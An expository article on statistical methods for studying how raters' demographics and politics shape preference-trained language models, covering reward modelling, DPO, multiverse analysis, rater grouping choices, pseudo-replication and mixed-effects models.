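# Preregistration, replication and multiverse analysis in studies of how raters shape aligned language models

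## How raters' judgments enter a model, and where researchers make choices

Large language models learn first from vast amounts of text and then, in part, from raters, the people who judge their answers. Raters differ in politics, sex, ethnicity and country, and many researchers have asked whether these differences carry over into the finished model. On politics, their answers conflict. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, reviews earlier work and names human feedback as the likely reason that models lean left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that most models' political stances already match their training text before any human feedback. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, suspects the test itself, because a questionnaire that forces a model to agree or disagree leaves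 no room for a balanced answer.

These claims do not strictly contradict each other, because the researchers examined different models with different instruments. But those differences make it hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the methods.

### From a rating to a trained model

Developers begin with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. They usually then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference training, which uses raters' judgments. Each version saved during training is called a checkpoint.

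To collect preference data for training, developers show a rater a prompt and two or more responses, and the rater either scores each response or picks the better one. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the choice between scores and rankings as the largest decision in collecting this data. Developers commonly train on rankings, and even when raters use an eight-step preference scale, developers typically reduce the answer to "A over B".

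Turning scores into pairs requires researchers to make choices. Suppose a rater gives four responses 80, 77, 40 and 20 points. Taking every pair yields six comparisons. Treating gaps of five points or less as ties leaves five, and pairing the top response with one randomly chosen lower response leaves one. A more generous rater who gives the same responses 95, 92, 55 and 35 points produces the same pairs, so the pairs don't record the difference in generosity.

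A reward model is a model that learns from these pairs to give any response a score. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, sets out the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, for the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and the probability depends only on the difference between them. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P over all pairs.

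A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses without drifting too far from its starting point. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this process:

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(β × reward)

The constant β sets how much weight the reward carries against the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula so that the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability and the starting model's replaces the reward, then substitutes this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Developers can then train the language model directly on the preference pairs. With either method, someone must still question the resulting checkpoint and score its answers.

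### Effects in the ratings, the reward model and the trained model

A rater effect is a difference caused by who gave the feedback. It can appear in the ratings, in a reward model or in a trained language model. Researchers sometimes measure it at one of these levels and draw conclusions about another, which is risky.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, studied both raters' judgments and the models trained on them. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses, and conservative raters scored them 27% higher on emotional awareness than liberal raters did. The team then used DPO to train separate models on each group's feedback. When another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the results, the liberal-trained models scored higher on emotional awareness by an average of 0.049 across seven model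 architectures, although the raters' scores might suggest the opposite.

Both results can be correct. Like the generous rater above, a group can score every response higher without ranking them differently, and DPO learns from the ranking. Two groups may also give the same average score while disagreeing about which response is best. Comparing averages would then show no rater effect, although models trained on the two groups' pairs could differ.

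Some differences between ratings are also unrelated to the rater's background. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) contains 44 cases in which one person rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt twice, with scores 15 to 90 points apart on a 100-point scale. The search kept only gaps of at least 15 points, so these cases don't show how often raters are inconsistent.

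Developers build reward models from existing language models, and the choice of base model affects what the reward model favours. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama, Meta's family of models, favoured words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The difference remained when the preference data and the training procedure were identical. In Elle's comparison of seven reward models, the match with raters' opinions also depended mainly on the reward model, ranging from 0.732 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the same pool of people. However, the ranking of groups by how closely they matched each model stayed fairly consistent. A researcher who compares two groups' reward models therefore has to hold the base model fixed, and even then the finding may not carry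 over to a different base.

The reward model only partly determines how the trained model behaves. One reason is the choice of β in the formula above. For example, a model might give response A a probability of 90% and response B 10%, while the reward model scores B one point higher. With the same raters and reward model, the trained model produces A 77% of the time if β is 1, but 14% of the time if β is 4.

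A reward model's benchmark score does not always predict how well the language model trained with it performs. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), a group of eight strong reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the language models trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of these was trained with the lowest-scoring reward model. *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.366 between a reward model's accuracy on one benchmark and the performance of the model trained with it. With 17 reward models, *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found almost no relationship for one benchmark (less than 10% shared variance) but a strong one for another (more than 60%). All these experiments concern the quality of reward models rather than the identity of raters. They give researchers a reason to test the trained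 model, but they do not show that rater effects disappear during training.

Not every change after preference training is a rater effect. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the goals developers set, such as harmlessness, correlate with left-leaning principles. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but if it holds, raters of any political persuasion who followed instructions based on those goals might move a model in the same direction. Researchers can separate the effect of the goals from the effect of the raters only by comparing different raters.

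### The PRISM dataset

Such comparisons need data that record who the raters were, and few datasets do. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected them. Many researchers instead use PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected between 22 November and 22 December 2023 and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. It contains survey answers from 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom gave 68,371 ratings in 8,011 conversations with 21 language models.

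Participants first filled in a survey and then wrote their own prompts. They chose between an unguided conversation, one about their values and one about a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The system recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the participant. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two responses at each turn. Kirk and colleagues recruited census-matched samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States, and spread the rest across other regions. Everyone spoke English, and the sample as a whole still leans White, Western and educated.

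Letting raters write the prompts makes the conversations more natural, but it complicates comparisons. The 8,011 conversations contain 7,811 different opening prompts, so two raters seldom judged the same response. Older participants talked about elections more than younger ones did, so if the two age groups favour different models, the reason may be their taste or that some models handle elections better. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this problem and look for prompts that different groups share, such as a cluster of near-identical questions about whether God exists from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Ali and colleagues avoided it by drawing every rater's items from one common set of 1,761 prompt–response pairs. Lambert also raises the open question of whether, in designs like PRISM's, the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers, given the risk of rewarding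 flattery.

Each participant gave about 49 ratings on average. Treating these as ratings from 49 independent people would be pseudo-replication, which means counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units. The intraclass correlation, the share of total variance that lies between raters, indicates how serious the problem is. A mixed-effects model addresses it by estimating average effects together with the variation between raters and between items.

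The survey recorded the following about each rater:

- age, gender, ethnicity and religion
- education, employment status and marital status
- proficiency in English
- country of birth and country of residence
- familiarity with language models and use of them
- the importance the rater attached to qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity
- two short texts, one on the rater's own values and one on how an AI should behave

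PRISM's codebook does not include political orientation, so a researcher who wants to compare left-wing and right-wing raters has to infer their politics, perhaps from the text about values. Two researchers might well infer them differently. Ali and colleagues asked their raters about their politics directly.

### How defensible choices produce false findings

Researcher degrees of freedom are choices in data handling and analysis that a researcher could defensibly have made differently, and they exist even when researchers act in good faith. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), for example, keeps only first-turn responses of at least three words, in conversations with at least two such responses. That leaves 29,347 of PRISM's 68,371 ratings, or 43%. The rule is sensible, because later turns compare two answers from the same model. Kirk and colleagues had a different purpose, comparing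 models, and limited that analysis to 1,246 participants with equal numbers of each conversation type. They warn that dividing their data in other ways may give different results.

Researchers who try several options and report only the one that gave a statistically significant result are more likely to report a false positive. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A single test of an effect that does not exist therefore gives a false positive 5% of the time. For 20 independent tests of such effects, the probability of no false positives is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the probability of at least one is about 64%.

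Researchers can compensate for running many tests by tightening the significance threshold, but this correction only covers the tests they count. Barmettler corrected for 30 primary tests. Without the correction, the risk of at least one false positive would be 79% if the tests were independent.

A researcher might have feedback from 1,000 raters who each placed themselves on a scale from 1 (left) to 7 (right). She trains one model on the left-wing raters' preference pairs and another on the right-wing raters' pairs, and wants to know whether the second ends up further to the right. She could drop the raters at 4, count them as left, count them as right, or compare only the ends of the scale. To measure the outcome, she could use an agree-or-disagree questionnaire, open-ended questions or votes on concrete proposals. She could test the checkpoint after one pass through the data, the one after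 three passes, or the one that best predicts choices she held back from training. Four groupings, three outcomes and three checkpoints make 36 specifications, each a full set of choices that yields one estimate.

She starts by dropping the people at 4, using the questionnaire and testing after one pass, and finds no significant difference. She reasons that questionnaires are crude and tries open-ended questions, which bring the result closer to significance. Moderates may be diluting the contrast, so she compares only the ends of the scale. The models also look undertrained, so she trains them for three passes, and the difference becomes significant. She had a reason for every step, but her paper describes only the final analysis. If all 36 specifications had been independent tests of an effect that does not exist, the chance of at least one significant result would have been 84%. The true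 risk is lower because the specifications share raters and models, but it is still above the 5% that her paper implies. She also trained only one model per group, each with a single random seed and data sample, so a different seed might have produced a similar gap even if politics had no effect.

Researchers preregister a study by filing a dated public record of their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data. If a researcher names her grouping, outcome and checkpoint in advance, readers can tell the planned test from later ones, though the plan itself may still be poor.

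Replication means repeating a study, with the same raters, new raters or new models, to see whether its result holds. If the original finding were a false positive, an independent repeat of the same test would come out significant in the same direction only about one time in forty. A failed repeat is harder to interpret, since a small study can miss a real effect.

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all defensible specifications and report all the results. A specification curve plots these estimates in order of size, with the choices behind each one shown below. For the imagined study, readers would see all 36 estimates and could check whether the rightward shift appears in all of them or only when the researcher leaves out the moderates and trains for three passes.

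## Sorting raters into groups

The imagined researcher considered four groupings, all based on one political scale. With real raters, she would also have to decide which attribute to use, how finely to divide it, which group to compare the others with, and what to do with a category with only three people. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from ratings of how offensive or unsafe a text is rather than from preference data, but the grouping problem is the same.

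### Which attribute

A study that compares raters only by sex can miss differences by race and age. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected POPQUORN, an early dataset on how raters' backgrounds affect their ratings, from Americans who matched the national population by sex, age and race. In its offensiveness task, 262 raters gave 13,036 ratings to 1,500 Reddit comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Women rated the same comments 0.02 points lower than men, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Compared with Asian raters, Black raters scored them 0.18 points higher and Hispanic raters 0.41 points lower. Raters aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest raters.

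The attribute used to group raters also matters when people compare language models. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to talk to pairs of models drawn from a set of 28 and pick the better one. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the United Kingdom it fell from second to tenth. As with PRISM, participants chose their own topics, so some of the age difference may come from what they asked about.

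"Politics" can mean ideology or party, and the choice can change how strongly it appears to influence raters' labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 34 raters labelled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. The team measured the association between raters' backgrounds and their labels with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). For speculation, V was a moderate 0.27 when they grouped raters by ideology and 0.17 when they grouped the same people by party. For conspiracy, there was almost no association with either ideology (0.06) or party (0.07).

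### How many categories, and where to cut

Broad categories put more raters in each group, which makes the averages more precise but can hide differences within a group. In POPQUORN, the three oldest age bands differed from the youngest by 0.00, 0.31 and 0.12 points. Petrova and colleagues use one band for everyone over 55. If POPQUORN's three bands held equal numbers of ratings, merging them that way would produce a single difference of 0.14 and hide the larger difference for people in their early sixties. That larger difference may be due to chance, though. With 262 raters in ten age bands, the average band holds 26 people, and a few unusually strict ones could produce the peak.

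When raters are sorted on an ideology scale, it is hard to decide what to do with the moderates. Suppose 300 liberals, 300 moderates and 300 conservatives score the same response out of 100. The liberals average 60 and the conservatives 66. The table shows the conservative average minus the liberal average under three ways of handling the moderates.

| Treatment of the moderates | Gap if moderates average 63 | Gap if moderates average 72 |
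|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 6 | 6 |
| Count them as liberals | 4.5 | 0 |
| Count them as conservatives | 4.5 | 9 |

When moderates score between liberals and conservatives, merging them with either group shrinks the gap. When they score higher than both, the gap disappears or grows by half, depending on which group the researcher adds them to. If they averaged 75, counting them as liberals would reverse the gap, with "liberals" at 67.5 and conservatives at 66.

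The election study shows that centrists can differ from raters on both the left and the right. They applied the speculation label most often, which is why ideology has the strongest association in the study even though the trend from left to right is tiny (a rank correlation of about −0.07). A researcher who tested only for a trend would have found almost nothing, and merging centrists with conservatives would have made conservatives appear to use the label more often than they did.

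These groups are also very small. The 34 raters included 16 who were liberal to some degree, 11 centrists and 6 conservatives, and only 3 called themselves Republicans. Wang and colleagues tested about 3,000 judgements per label as if they were independent, so their p-values overstate the evidence. The 0.27 figure may describe the habits of a few people.

### Which reference group

A regression usually reports each category's difference from one reference category. Changing the reference category doesn't change the model's predictions, but it changes which differences appear in the results with a p-value.

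Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reran the POPQUORN regression using raters over 65 as the reference group instead of the youngest, and raters with a college degree instead of those who had finished only high school. Raters aged 40 to 44 differed from the reference group by 0.04 points (p = 0.39) in the original and 0.15 points (p < 0.001) in the rerun. For raters with a graduate degree, the difference went from 0.05 points (p = 0.07) to 0.07 points (p = 0.01). A reader who looks only for significant results would conclude that education mattered in the rerun but not in the original, though both teams fitted essentially the same model to the same ratings.

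Testing the attribute as a whole, to see whether the categories differ at all, avoids this problem. A researcher who wants individual contrasts should avoid a small reference group, because its uncertainty enters every comparison.

### What to do with small groups

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, studied 252 raters in the United States and India who judged 1,340 chatbot conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure. Seven raters didn't fit the main ethnic categories. Four were Middle Eastern or North African, one identified as "Other" and two preferred not to answer. The team merged them into one category, partly to protect their anonymity. This group's odds of withholding a "safe" rating were 2.6 times those of White raters, and the analysis gave an 89% probability that the difference was large. No other ethnic category differed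 clearly when considered alone. But the seven share no background that could explain the result, and the "Other" category in a new sample would contain a different mixture of people.

Other researchers remove small groups. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, analysed judgements of whether tweets were sexist. They dropped every category with less than 2% of the raters, which removed 69 of the 725 raters, including the three who were Middle Eastern. They also merged 45 countries into five regions. Their analysis therefore has no Middle Eastern raters, who make up the majority of the most distinctive ethnic category in the other study.

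Catch-all categories are also a problem when raters are grouped by language. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), participants chose between an adversarial response and one that developers had altered to reduce harm. Compared with native English speakers, people in the "Others" language group were 40% more likely to prefer the altered response, while speakers of South Asian languages were 50% less likely. The overall analysis found no significant effect of location, language or experience. An author reporting selectively could emphasize either the large percentages or the null result from the same data.

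### Whether to test intersections

An intersection is a combination of attributes, such as ethnicity and gender, whose effect differs from what the separate attributes would predict. Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of gender alone, and none of ethnicity apart from the merged group. Combinations looked different. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to withhold a "safe" rating, while East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 53.5% lower than White men's. A study with a single "Asian" category, such as POPQUORN, would have averaged these opposite tendencies. (Age had a strong effect as well, but the paper contradicts itself on the direction: its results describe older raters as less likely to answer "safe", and its discussion describes younger raters as more likely to answer "unsafe".)

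Sorting raters by intersections of demographic traits can leave very few people in each group. The sample contained 24 East Asian raters, men and women together, and 10 Indigenous raters. Among Indigenous raters with no more than a high-school education, the estimated odds of an "unsafe" rating were 3.12 times those of White raters, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 15.71. The interval includes both slightly lower odds and odds almost sixteen times as high. Adding intersections to the model raised the share of variation explained by demographics and the phase of data collection only from 28.1% to 29.7%.

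Later work supports studying combinations of traits more than it supports any particular combination. Maurer and colleagues reanalysed four datasets of harmful language, with more than 205,000 ratings in total. They tested up to 19 rater traits together with features of the texts, such as the number of hateful words, and combinations of these. Their method pulls small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they kept only effects whose 90% interval excluded zero. In POPQUORN and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, no rater trait met this criterion on its own.

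Some combinations did survive. In the hate-speech corpus, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals. A comparison of age groups that ignored politics might find no difference. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters' scores, so the size of an age gap depends partly on which comments the researcher selects.

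Having so many possible combinations raises the risk of spurious findings, and the team had up to 5,264 effects to consider. One surviving effect linked Hindu raters to texts full of slang, misspellings and unusual characters, but it turned out to reflect which texts those raters happened to receive. In a third dataset, the team randomly split 4,309 raters into two halves that had similar backgrounds and had rated the same comments. Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. A researcher who finds an interesting intersection in one sample should therefore treat it as a hypothesis to test in another.

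### Whether to adjust for other attributes

Adjusting for other attributes can reverse a comparison between groups of raters. Mohammadi and colleagues adjusted each attribute for the others and found that Black raters' odds of calling a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of White raters. The odds for raters living in Africa were 0.06 times those for raters living in Europe. Together, these estimates imply that a Black rater in Africa would have about 0.3 times the odds of a White rater in Europe. Black raters therefore appear much more likely to see sexism than White raters in the same region, but Black raters in Africa appear less likely to see it than White raters in Europe. The within-region estimate depends heavily on raters whose ethnicity is uncommon in their region.

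Leaving out an attribute can also mislead. Homan and colleagues recruited many of their raters in India, but their models include no term for country. The estimates for South Asian raters may therefore partly reflect the effect of living in India rather than ethnicity.

Researchers can also adjust for too much. In the largest dataset that Maurer and colleagues examined, only two rater characteristics survived in all three subsets they analysed: whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. Both come close to restating the toxicity rating. Adjusting a liberal–conservative gap for attitudes like these would probably remove much of it, because such attitudes are part of how politics affects a rating. That is reasonable if the researcher wants to know what gap remains among people with the same attitudes, but a mistake if she wants the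 whole difference between the groups.

Finally, people within a group differ in how strictly they rate. When Maurer and colleagues used a mixed-effects model to give each POPQUORN rater a personal baseline, none of the demographic differences remained significant. The estimates barely changed. For Black raters, the difference from Asian raters went from 0.18 to 0.19 points, but its standard error rose from 0.04 to 0.16. POPQUORN's racial and age differences may be real, but 262 raters are too few to establish them or to rule out a gender difference. With the larger standard error, the data are compatible with women rating anywhere from 0.16 points lower than men to 0.13 points higher.

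### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy, which the sociologist W. S. Robinson described in 1950, is the assumption that a group's average describes its individual members. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) give the example that White raters may on average be more likely to label African-American English as toxic, but this need not be true of any particular White rater.

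A real gap between groups can have almost no predictive value. Suppose two groups of 1,000 raters average 3.2 and 3.0 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The gap is about 4.5 times its standard error, so chance alone would almost never produce it. Yet if ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring group gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group only 56% of the time. Group membership explains 1% of the variation, and using it to predict individual ratings reduces the typical error by about half a percent. Recruiting a million raters would make the gap more certain but would not make group membership more predictive.

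Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether grouping raters by demographics helps a model predict their ratings, using 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each rater, trained on that person's own ratings. They then added a layer shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they built a version with randomly assigned groups. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 100, the basic model scored 68.0 for men, against 67.7 with real groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. No difference was significant for any group. Because the basic model had already learned from each rater's past ratings, the experiment shows that group membership adds little to personal history, but not that it is useless when a researcher has no personal history.

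*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion with ratings from the same source. Adding demographic information to the model cut the average error in predicting an individual rating from 0.88 to 0.79 points on a five-point scale. Also adding survey answers about online experiences cut it to 0.69. But fewer than 9% of the combined profiles belonged to more than one rater, so a model could use them to identify individual raters and learn how each one rates, rather than how people of that kind rate.

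In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) assembled 147,297 ratings from 2,614 American raters across five tasks, and trained each version of their model 30 times. Age, gender, race and education improved predictions for raters who had appeared in training, but an identification number for each rater improved them much more. The demographic gains came mainly from raters with a unique combination of attributes. For new raters, demographic information made almost no difference.

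This explanation for the earlier conflict is plausible but not conclusive. Adding identification numbers made Fleisig and colleagues' predictions slightly worse, which they attribute to their language model using numbers poorly. Their profiles also included political stance and the importance of religion, while neither study by Orlikowski's teams tested politics. The strongest evidence that demographics fail to predict individuals therefore leaves out political stance, which is central to the dispute about political slant.

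### Whom a model serves, and what raters value

Some researchers take the group differences as a reason to ask whom a model serves. Petrova and colleagues argue that a single leaderboard hides that older and younger users prefer different models. Elle's finding that reward models rank groups consistently, with a rank correlation of 0.67 in one set of survey questions, raises the same question. When Ali and colleagues trained separate models on White and Black raters' feedback, the models also differed in emotional awareness, though by only 0.046. The group average is the right quantity for such questions. A company choosing a model for older customers needs to know what they prefer on the whole, and doesn't have to predict any one customer's answer.

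Others regard demographics as weak proxies for values. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between possible actions in a set of scenarios, and their preferences were similar across nationalities, ages and genders. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested whether language models could be made to judge texts as members of particular groups would. Only 5 of 11 demographic profiles moved the models' ratings in the direction that the group actually differed from the average, about what chance would produce. This second result is weaker evidence about people, because the groups may differ in ways that the models fail to reproduce.

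Mohammadi and colleagues report that demographic factors account for 8% of the variation in their sexism labels, but elsewhere in the paper they attribute the 8% to demographics and residual error together. It appears to be residual error alone. They give variances of 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for raters and 0.30 for languages, and a logistic regression of this kind also has a fixed residual variance of about 3.29, which is 7.7% of the total. The differences between individual raters that demographics left unexplained make up about 13%.

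The two positions are compatible, because one concerns averages and the other concerns individuals. The average matters more in a study of trained models, since training pools the feedback of everyone in a group. But a poor proxy makes a difference between group averages harder to detect. Suppose raters' choices depend mainly on their attitude to authority, and liberals and conservatives overlap heavily in that attitude. Two sets of preference data sorted by politics will then look much alike. A researcher who trains a model on each set and finds no difference may have learned only that politics is a poor way to group her raters. Grouping the same people by their answers to a question about authority could produce a larger difference.

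## Repeated ratings from the same people: nested designs, pseudo-replication and mixed-effects models

After sorting raters into groups, a researcher has to work out how precisely the ratings measure each group's average. Most people in these studies gave many ratings. Two thousand ratings from 20 people may show the same gap between liberals and conservatives as 2,000 ratings from 2,000 people, but with only 20 people, one or two unusually harsh conservatives could produce the gap. Kraus and Kroll (2025) note in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that the field has no widely accepted standard for analysing human-preference data, so the statistical model is another defensible choice that can change a finding.

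### Nested and crossed designs

Ratings are nested in raters, because each rating comes from one person. Raters are nested in groups if each person is assigned to only one group, such as liberal or conservative. An item is a prompt and a response to it. In a crossed design every rater judges the same items, while in a nested design each rater judges items that no other rater judges.

| Rater | Group | Items in a crossed design | Items in a nested design |
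|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Liberal | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ben | Liberal | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Carla | Conservative | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Dan | Conservative | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 |

In the crossed design, a researcher can compare Ana's and Carla's scores for the same three items. In the nested design, Carla may give lower scores because she is stricter or because items 7, 8 and 9 are worse, and the researcher can't separate the two explanations from the data.

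The last phase of Homan and colleagues' data collection was fully crossed, with 104 raters each judging the same 350 conversations. Ali and colleagues gave each participant five items at random from their common set, so about three people rated each item. This design is only partly crossed, but random assignment means that one group can receive better responses than another only by chance. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, which nests items in raters, but the average participant rated 14 of the 21 language models, so raters and language models are largely crossed.

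### Why self-written prompts mix taste with topic

Suppose liberals and conservatives both give a language model 80 points for answers about recipes and 60 for answers about abortion. If 70% of the liberals' prompts concern recipes and 70% of the conservatives' concern abortion, the liberals' average is 74 and the conservatives' is 66. The eight-point gap comes only from what the two groups asked about.

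Groups in PRISM raised different topics. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether participants' backgrounds predicted which topics they raised, controlling for the type of conversation. They found that 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary participants asked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and Black participants asked about climate change less often than White participants.

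Language models also differ in which conversations they handle well. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. A group that raises more controversial subjects could appear to prefer Zephyr for that reason alone.

Adjusting for topic helps only partly. The 22 topics cover 70% of the prompts, and two people who both ask about elections may still ask questions of very different difficulty. More elaborate statistics can't solve this, because a response that only one person rated gives no evidence about how anyone else would have rated it. Mixing taste with topic is harmless only if the researcher wants to know how satisfied each group is with the answers it gets in ordinary use, since the choice of topic is then part of what she is measuring.

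### Pseudo-replication and the design effect

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert introduced the term pseudo-replication in a 1984 critique of field experiments. An ecologist might fertilise one plot, leave another alone and measure 50 plants in each. She has 100 measurements but only two plots, and the plots may differ in soil or shade. In studies of raters, each person corresponds to a plot, and that person's ratings correspond to the measurements within it.

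The cost follows from a short derivation. Suppose each of k raters gives m ratings. Each rating is the sum of an overall average, the rater's personal leniency and something specific to that rating. If leniency has variance τ² and the specific part has variance σ², the intraclass correlation is

ρ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Averaging one person's ratings shrinks the specific part but leaves the leniency untouched, so that person's average has variance τ² + σ²/m. The average over all k raters has variance

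(τ² + σ²/m) / k

If the km ratings had all come from different people, the variance would have been

(τ² + σ²) / (km)

The ratio of the actual variance to this one is the design effect, which survey statisticians owe to Leslie Kish:

(mτ² + σ²) / (τ² + σ²) = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would measure a group's average equally well. The table applies this to two datasets, with correlations assumed for illustration.

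| | Ali and colleagues | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 5,475 | 68,371 |
| Raters | 1,095 | 1,396 |
| Ratings per rater | 5 | about 49 |
| Assumed intraclass correlation | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Design effect | 2.2 | 10.6 |
| Equivalent independent ratings | about 2,490 | about 6,450 |

PRISM has more than twelve times as many ratings as Ali and colleagues' data, but its effective sample size for comparing groups is only about 2.6 times as large. Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, so a researcher who ignored the repeated ratings would report standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.5 for Ali and colleagues' data and 3.3 for PRISM.

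The assumed values are plausible. When Maurer and colleagues gave each POPQUORN rater a separate baseline, the standard error of the estimate for Black raters quadrupled. At about 50 ratings per person, that increase corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between ratings from the same person.

The 5,475 ratings are for one quality, such as toxicity. Ali and colleagues' participants scored every response on five qualities, giving 27,375 ratings in total. Pooling all of these as independent would overstate the evidence further.

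Collecting more ratings from the same people soon adds little. Ratings from k people are equivalent to at most k/ρ independent ratings, which is 6,980 for PRISM. Doubling the ratings per person would raise the equivalent number from about 6,450 to 6,700, while doubling the number of people would raise it to about 12,900. The formula also assumes that everyone gives the same number of ratings, so it overstates the equivalent number if a few people contribute far more than the rest.

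Repeated ratings are still useful, especially for comparing language models. If each rater scores two models, her leniency raises both scores and cancels out of the difference. Leniency does not cancel in a comparison between groups of raters, because each rater belongs to only one group, so repeated ratings improve that comparison much less.

### Writing out the mixed-effects model

The simplest remedy is to average each person's ratings and compare the averages. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, recommends this when the researcher is interested in the average for each unit. Averaging works well if everyone rated the same items, but it discards information about which items each person saw.

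A mixed-effects model keeps that information. For rater j's score of item i, it can take the form

score_ij = β₀ + β₁ × group_j + u_j + v_i + e_ij

Here group_j is 0 for a liberal and 1 for a conservative. The first coefficient, β₀, is the liberals' average, and β₁ is the gap the researcher wants to estimate. The next two terms are random intercepts. The rater's leniency is u_j, the item's general quality is v_i, and e_ij is whatever remains. The model treats the leniencies as draws from a bell curve with mean zero, does the same for item quality, and estimates how wide each curve is. In lme4, a widely used package for the statistical language R, the formula is

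score ~ group + (1 | rater) + (1 | item)

Homan and colleagues prefer such models to older methods because every rating belongs both to a rater and to a conversation, and these two sources of dependence overlap. Ordinary regression assumes that ratings are independent, while classical analysis of variance can handle separate sets of dependencies but not overlapping ones.

The rater intercept accounts for how strict each person is. Leaving it out is pseudo-replication, because it treats repeated ratings from one person as independent, and it makes the standard error of the difference between groups too small. The intercept has to be random, because a separate fixed coefficient for every rater would account for all differences between people, including any difference between the groups. Assuming that the intercepts follow a bell curve also pulls the estimates for people with few ratings towards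 the average, so someone who gave only two ratings, both very low, isn't estimated to be extremely harsh.

**The item intercept** accounts for some responses being better than others. If everyone rates the same items, a poor response lowers both groups' averages equally, so leaving this term out doesn't shift the gap between them. If each rater receives a different small set of items, some raters get worse responses than others, which makes the gap noisier without an item term. If the groups received systematically different items, the gap would be biased.

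Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, measured the loss of precision in a related setting, where six language models answered the same 1,497 test questions. His first analysis had a random intercept for each question's subject, such as law or physics, but none for the question itself. Adding an intercept for each question reduced the standard error of the difference between two language models from 0.0157 to 0.0130. Leaving it out reduced precision as much as discarding about 31% of the questions would.

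Ali and colleagues' regression has a similar gap. It includes random intercepts for participants and for "context", which appears to mean the five instructions used to generate the responses, such as answering as a Republican voter or as an empathetic person, but not for individual responses. Two responses to the same instruction can differ greatly in toxicity, and that difference goes into the residual. Because each participant received items at random, the omission should reduce precision rather than create false differences between groups.

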